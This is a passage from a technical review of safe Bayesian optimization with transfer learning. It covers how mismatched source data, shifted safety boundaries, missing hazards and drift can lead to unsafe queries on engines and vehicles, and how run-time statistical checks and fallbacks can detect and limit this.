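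Other recent studies also rely on simulation. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* tunes antennas in a simulated mobile network. In a real network, testing one setting can take a day. The algorithm compares how the antennas respond to changes in beam width, finds the one most similar to the antenna being tuned, and transfers ten of its data points about a different setting, such as tilt. This assumes that antennas that respond alike to one setting also respond alike to another, which was true in the simulation. The transferred data helped most in the early steps.

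*Sample-Efficient Bayesian Transfer Learning for Online Machine Parameter Optimization* (2025) optimizes a laser cutter's settings using a model fitted to earlier data. It drew its sources from 30 cutting tasks and used only those with a sheet thickness and laser power similar to the target's, because sources that are too different can make results worse. *Constrained Bayesian Optimisation with Multiple Information Sources* reports gains even from weakly correlated sources. But in its design problems, a trial that breaks a constraint wastes an evaluation and damages nothing, so the model can rely on a poor source and be corrected later.

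### Tests on real hardware

Few hardware experiments test transfer, and fewer also enforce a safety limit. In *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, Zhao, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2025) tuned the six-parameter steering controller of a self-driving Volkswagen Golf GTI. They first ran 80 simulated trials on an oval track. Their joint model is HGP with a free weight on the source. The objective they minimized combines the car's deviation from its planned path and heading with the roughness of its steering.

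The algorithm then chose 17 controllers for the real car. The first, which it picked from simulation data alone, was the best of the experiment. Its cost was 0.258, compared with 0.351 for a controller engineers had tuned by hand and 0.282 for the one that had done best in simulation. Five of the other 16 (runs 4, 5, 7, 10 and 11) failed to complete the lap.

These failures are not evidence against safe transfer, because the method had no safe set. But they show that source data can lead to an excellent first choice without making later choices safe. Expected improvement, the acquisition function used here, is designed to try uncertain settings, and nothing in the algorithm ruled out the dangerous ones. Zhao and colleagues name safe Bayesian optimization as the next step.

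They had also tested in simulation how much an inaccurate source matters, by changing a tyre parameter by 1%, 5% and 10%. As with the laser system, learning slowed as the source became less accurate, but even at 10% it was faster than learning without a source.

Two groups of hardware tests combine transfer with safety limits, both on precision motion systems. Rothfuss and colleagues ran theirs on the linear axis, and *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems* (2024) uses a task-parameter model with a safe fallback setting. Both take their source data from other tasks on the same kind of machine, so source and target are probably more alike than two different engines would be. No one appears to have tested using source data to jump to a detached safe region on a real machine.

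Single-system safe optimization has a longer record on hardware, but that record depends partly on cautious kernels. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), the most common choice is a Matérn-3/2 kernel with short lengthscales. Li and colleagues fitted the lengthscales to data instead. An engineer can shorten the fitted lengthscale for more caution, but halving it also halves the distance from each source or target reading within which new settings can be certified as safe.

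## How transfer leads to unsafe queries and how to notice

Li and colleagues did not test a misleading source, but a short calculation shows how much harm one can do. Take the distant setting from earlier, where plentiful source data put the source's safety value at 1.5 and the threshold is 0. Suppose the fitted ICM uses a correlation of 0.9, but the true correlation is 0.5. (These numbers are an illustration and come from none of the papers.)

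| | Model, ρ = 0.9 | Truth, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the target's safety value | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Risk of a violation | 0.1% | 19% |

The setting passes even with a margin of 3. If the algorithm queries ten such settings, all far apart, the chance of at least one violation is 1% under the model, but the true chance is 88%. Requiring the setting to pass with a margin of 2 at every plausible ρ would rule it out once the plausible range extended below 0.8.

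### Why more source data do not help

Let v be the remaining variance of the source's value at the distant setting. Under ICM, the target's variance there is

ρ²·v + (1 − ρ²).

More source data shrink v but leave the second term alone. The model sets that term at 0.19, and the truth is 0.75.

More source data can even lead the model to accept a dangerous setting that it would have rejected with less data. At v = 0.5, the model's standard deviation is 0.77 and the lower edge of its prediction is −0.19, so it rejects the setting. Once more source data brings v below 0.33, it accepts the setting.

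Extra source data also do little to improve the estimate of ρ, because the smaller data set limits its precision, as Hvarfner and colleagues point out. For example, 20 target readings give at most 20 pairs to compare, whether the source has 500 readings or 5,000.

### A shifted safety boundary

Two systems can also correlate well overall but differ enough in a small region to make a query there unsafe. Suppose two engines agree exactly except in 5% of the domain, where the new engine's safety value is lower by 1. The root-mean-square difference is √0.05 = 0.22. From well-spread data, HGP would learn roughly this standard deviation for the difference, which implies a correlation of 0.98. Inside the 5%, a setting with a source value of 0.6 passes the safety check because its lower edge, two standard deviations down, is 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15, but its true value is −0.4.

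More generally, if the gap extends over a share f of the domain, the fitted standard deviation is about √f times the gap. A margin of two standard deviations then covers the gap only if f is at least a quarter, so differences confined to a small part of the domain are the dangerous ones.

*Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues, 2019) reports a related effect in a simulated grid world. An agent learned from four earlier tasks which moves to avoid, mostly those that hit obstacles. When the researchers added or removed some obstacles, this knowledge was still a good starting point for learning what to avoid. They then moved most obstacles two cells up and to the right, so the layout looked much the same but the boundaries were no longer where the agent had learned them. In that case the earlier knowledge didn't help,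 and it slightly raised the initial learning error.

A shifted boundary shows up in the data as readings consistently below their predictions in one part of the domain. Averaging the errors over the whole domain hides this pattern. In the example with the two engines, the errors are far too large in 5% of the domain and zero elsewhere, yet their mean square equals the value the model predicts. The engineer therefore has to plot the errors against each input.

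### A hazard missing from the source

Suppose the new engine has a turbocharger and the old one did not, so the old log has no data on the temperature of the turbocharger's bearings. If the new engine has a sensor for that temperature, the engineer can add a limit on it and model it from target data alone. This is safe but slows exploration, because every setting has to satisfy every limit, and the new limit keeps the whole safe set near the seed data. Without a sensor, the data may give no warning before the bearings fail.

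Simulators also have such gaps. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists rare physical events, actuator dynamics and human responses among the things nominal simulation does not capture.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured the gap between simulation and reality with a real self-driving car. They simulated the car turning right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road, and counted a test as unsafe if the centres of the car and pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. They then repeated seven of the simulated tests on a track, using a dummy as the pedestrian.

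Five of the seven tests had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 track runs were safe. In the remaining run, the simulator had predicted a minimum distance of 5.85 metres, but the car came within 1.94 metres. With one unsafe run in 15, the true rate of unsafe runs could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. The other two tests had been unsafe in simulation. Five of their eight track runs were unsafe, and in one the car hit the dummy after its software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

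The near miss happened in a test with a comfortable predicted distance, larger than the 5.45 metres predicted for one of the tests that the researchers had classed as robustly safe. But its inputs, such as the moment when the pedestrian starts to walk, were close to those of unsafe tests, and on the track a person had to trigger the dummy by hand. A predicted value far above the threshold gives little protection if a small input error is enough to cross the boundary. A GP with too long a lengthscale also fails to show that the boundary is so near.

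Simulators can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared virtual and physical tests of a self-driving vehicle and found that attacks on the simulated camera images led to an overestimate of the number of failures. Such errors keep the learner from trying safe settings, but they don't damage the system.

Karimpanal and colleagues' analysis includes the same asymmetry. Suppose an agent has A possible actions, U of them unsafe, and let C be the share of unsafe actions that its transferred knowledge flags. If the agent uses that knowledge with probability p, its chance of an unsafe exploratory action changes by the factor

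1 − p(A·C − U)/(A − U).

With four actions, one of them unsafe, and p = 0.95, perfect knowledge cuts the risk to 5% of its former level, and C = 0.5 cuts it only to 68%. Below C = 0.25, the transferred knowledge is worse than none. At C = 0 the risk is 1.32 times as high as without it. (The formula assumes that the agent always rules out U actions, rightly or wrongly.)

### Badly fitted parameters

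Data from a good source can still mislead if the model is fitted badly. Li and colleagues suspect that LMC was overconfident early on GEngine because it had too many parameters. By their kernel formula, each LMC model there has 34 parameters: 26 lengthscales, six numbers for weights and system-specific variances, and two noise variances. But the full HGP has 30 and showed no such overconfidence, so the number of parameters alone doesn't explain it well. The problem is more likely that LMC had to learn how strongly the engines are related from twenty seed readings, whereas HGP fixes the weight on the source at one.

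An overfitted correlation tends to jump from one refit to the next, or to stick at 1. The likelihood can also have several peaks, and Lübsen and colleagues warn that the fit can get stuck on a poor one, so the fit is worth restarting from different initial values. If two fits explain the data about equally well but give correlations of 0.4 and 0.95, the safety check should use 0.4.

If the frozen source parameters are wrong, HGP's difference term grows to absorb the errors. The engineer can check for this before the run by leaving some source readings out of the fit and predicting them. In the earlier example of a doubled lengthscale, the model's standard deviation was 0.31 and the true one 0.56. About 27% of the held-out readings would fall more than two of the model's standard deviations from their predictions, compared with 4.6% if the model were correct. A wrong correlation between the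 engines would not affect this test, so the test helps distinguish the two faults.

### A target that drifts

An engine also changes during the run, for example as deposits build up or an injector wears. A GP without time as an input gives an old reading the same weight as a new one, so a setting that was safe in the morning still counts as safe in the evening.

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) simulates a safe region that moves back and forth. The starting point becomes unsafe at times, but SafeOpt continues to treat it as safe. The paper's algorithm, TVSafeOpt, adds time to the kernel and subtracts an allowance for how fast the safety function can change. In a simulated gas compressor station, its safe sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's but covered 40% less of the true safe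 region.

When the kernel includes time, a measurement becomes less informative about current safety as it ages. In the moving-region example, the safety function has a time lengthscale of 15 steps. With a margin of 2 and a noise variance of 0.01, a setting with a safety reading of 1 stays in the safe set for six steps and drops out at the seventh. Source data from an engine that ran years ago would therefore be useless, unless the engineer assumes that the source function stays fixed and only the difference between source and target drifts.

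The simplest test for drift is to measure a seed setting again every twenty queries or so. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two readings at the same setting has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a drop of 0.5 would stand out. But these repeats cannot reveal a drift that affects only full load.

### Monitoring the run

Constant safety margins void the formal guarantees, as Fiedler and colleagues found, so part of the evidence that a run is safe has to come from the run itself. The engineer can collect it as follows:

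1. Before each query, record the safety value and standard deviation predicted by the joint model and by a single-system model fitted to the target data alone.
2. After the query, record the reading and compute the joint model's standardized error, (reading − μ)/√(σ² + s²).
3. Average these errors separately for queries near the threshold and for each newly entered region.
4. Keep a running score of which model predicted the readings better.
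5. Count the violations.

These are ordinary statistical checks, but nobody appears to have tested them together in safe active learning with transfer. Hvarfner and colleagues list rules for when not to use transfer as one of the open problems.

If the model is right, the standardized errors behave like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. This holds even though the algorithm picks the settings, because the model makes each prediction before it sees the reading. The average of n errors then falls below −1.64/√n only 5% of the time.

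In the example with a true correlation of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.01, the first distant reading has a 37% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below its prediction, compared with 2.3% under a correct model. In nearly half of these cases the reading is still safe, so the errors can give a warning before any violation. Averaging five distant readings, each at a source value of 1.5, reveals the wrong correlation 76% of the time, and averaging ten reveals it 91% of the time. However, five such queries have a 66% chance of including at least one violation.

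Readings close to earlier target readings are much less useful for detecting a wrong correlation. With the same noise, the typical error far from other target readings is 2.1 times the model's predicted error, compared with about 1.6 times at a fifth of a lengthscale from one and 1.1 times at a twentieth. An algorithm that stays near its existing data will therefore produce errors close to the predicted size, whatever the true correlation is.

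A standard way to compare the joint model's predictions with the single-system model's is to score each prediction by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the actual reading. Predictions that are both accurate and confident score higher. At the distant setting, the single-system model predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The joint model scores an average of 1.3 points per reading higher than this if the correlation really is 0.9, but 1.4 points lower if it is 0.5.

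A falling score indicates that the source data are harmful, which cannot be determined from the errors alone. But the score hardly changes near the seed data, because the two models make almost the same predictions there. It also provides no information about a region until the engine has run there.

**Violations.** With a margin of 2, at most 2.3% of queries should be unsafe if the model is right. The next table gives alarm levels that a correct model would rarely reach:

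| Queries so far | Violations that raise the alarm | False alarm at a 2.3% rate | Alarm at a true rate of 10% | Alarm at a true rate of 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2% | 26% | 60% |
| 25 | 3 | 2% | 46% | 89% |
| 50 | 4 | 3% | 75% | 99% |

A more sensitive check adds up the model's predicted risk for each query to get the expected number of violations. If the risks average 0.5% and are accurate, the chance of two or more violations in 50 queries is only about 3%.

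The number of unsafe queries does not show whether transfer caused them. On GEngine, 4.6% of the single-system method's queries were unsafe. At that rate, the rule for 50 queries would be triggered about one time in five with no source data involved. Even 50 queries without a violation rule out only unsafe-query rates above 5.8% at 95% confidence.

Above all, like Safe-BOCP, the count reacts only after a violation has happened.

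Repeated checks also produce false alarms. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one, so a long run needs stricter cutoffs.

### Falling back to the single-system safe set

If the checks fail, the engineer can stop using source data to decide what is safe. Under ICM, setting ρ to zero would leave the shared lengthscale in place, so fitting a new safety model to the target readings alone is better. The source data can stay in the emission model, where a mistake wastes queries but does not make them unsafe.

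A stricter policy is to require from the start that both models accept a setting. The joint model can then rule out settings where the old engine overheated, but it cannot allow any that the single-system model rejects. This removes the danger in the first example, because the single-system model rejects the distant setting for any value of ρ.

The stricter policy cannot reach a detached safe region unless the unsafe strip in between is so narrow that the single-system model extends across it. On the Branin test function, it would have left one of the two safe regions unexplored, even though the source was a good one. The safe set would also grow no faster than without transfer.

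Falling back later costs less. The target readings already taken in a detached region remain valid and serve as new seed data there, so the engineer loses only the regions that the engine has not yet visited. This favours a graded response:

- After one reading more than two standard deviations below its prediction, refit the models and enter no new regions until further readings nearby agree with the new fit.
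- If the average error, the running score or the violation count reaches its alarm level, switch to the single-system safe set.
- If a repeated seed setting has become clearly less safe, stop the run.

The last rule differs from the one in *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems*, where the algorithm falls back on its known safe seed. If the system has drifted, that seed may no longer be safe. TVSafeOpt terminates when its safe set is empty. On a test bench, the engineers can shut the engine down and look for the cause before they collect new seed data.
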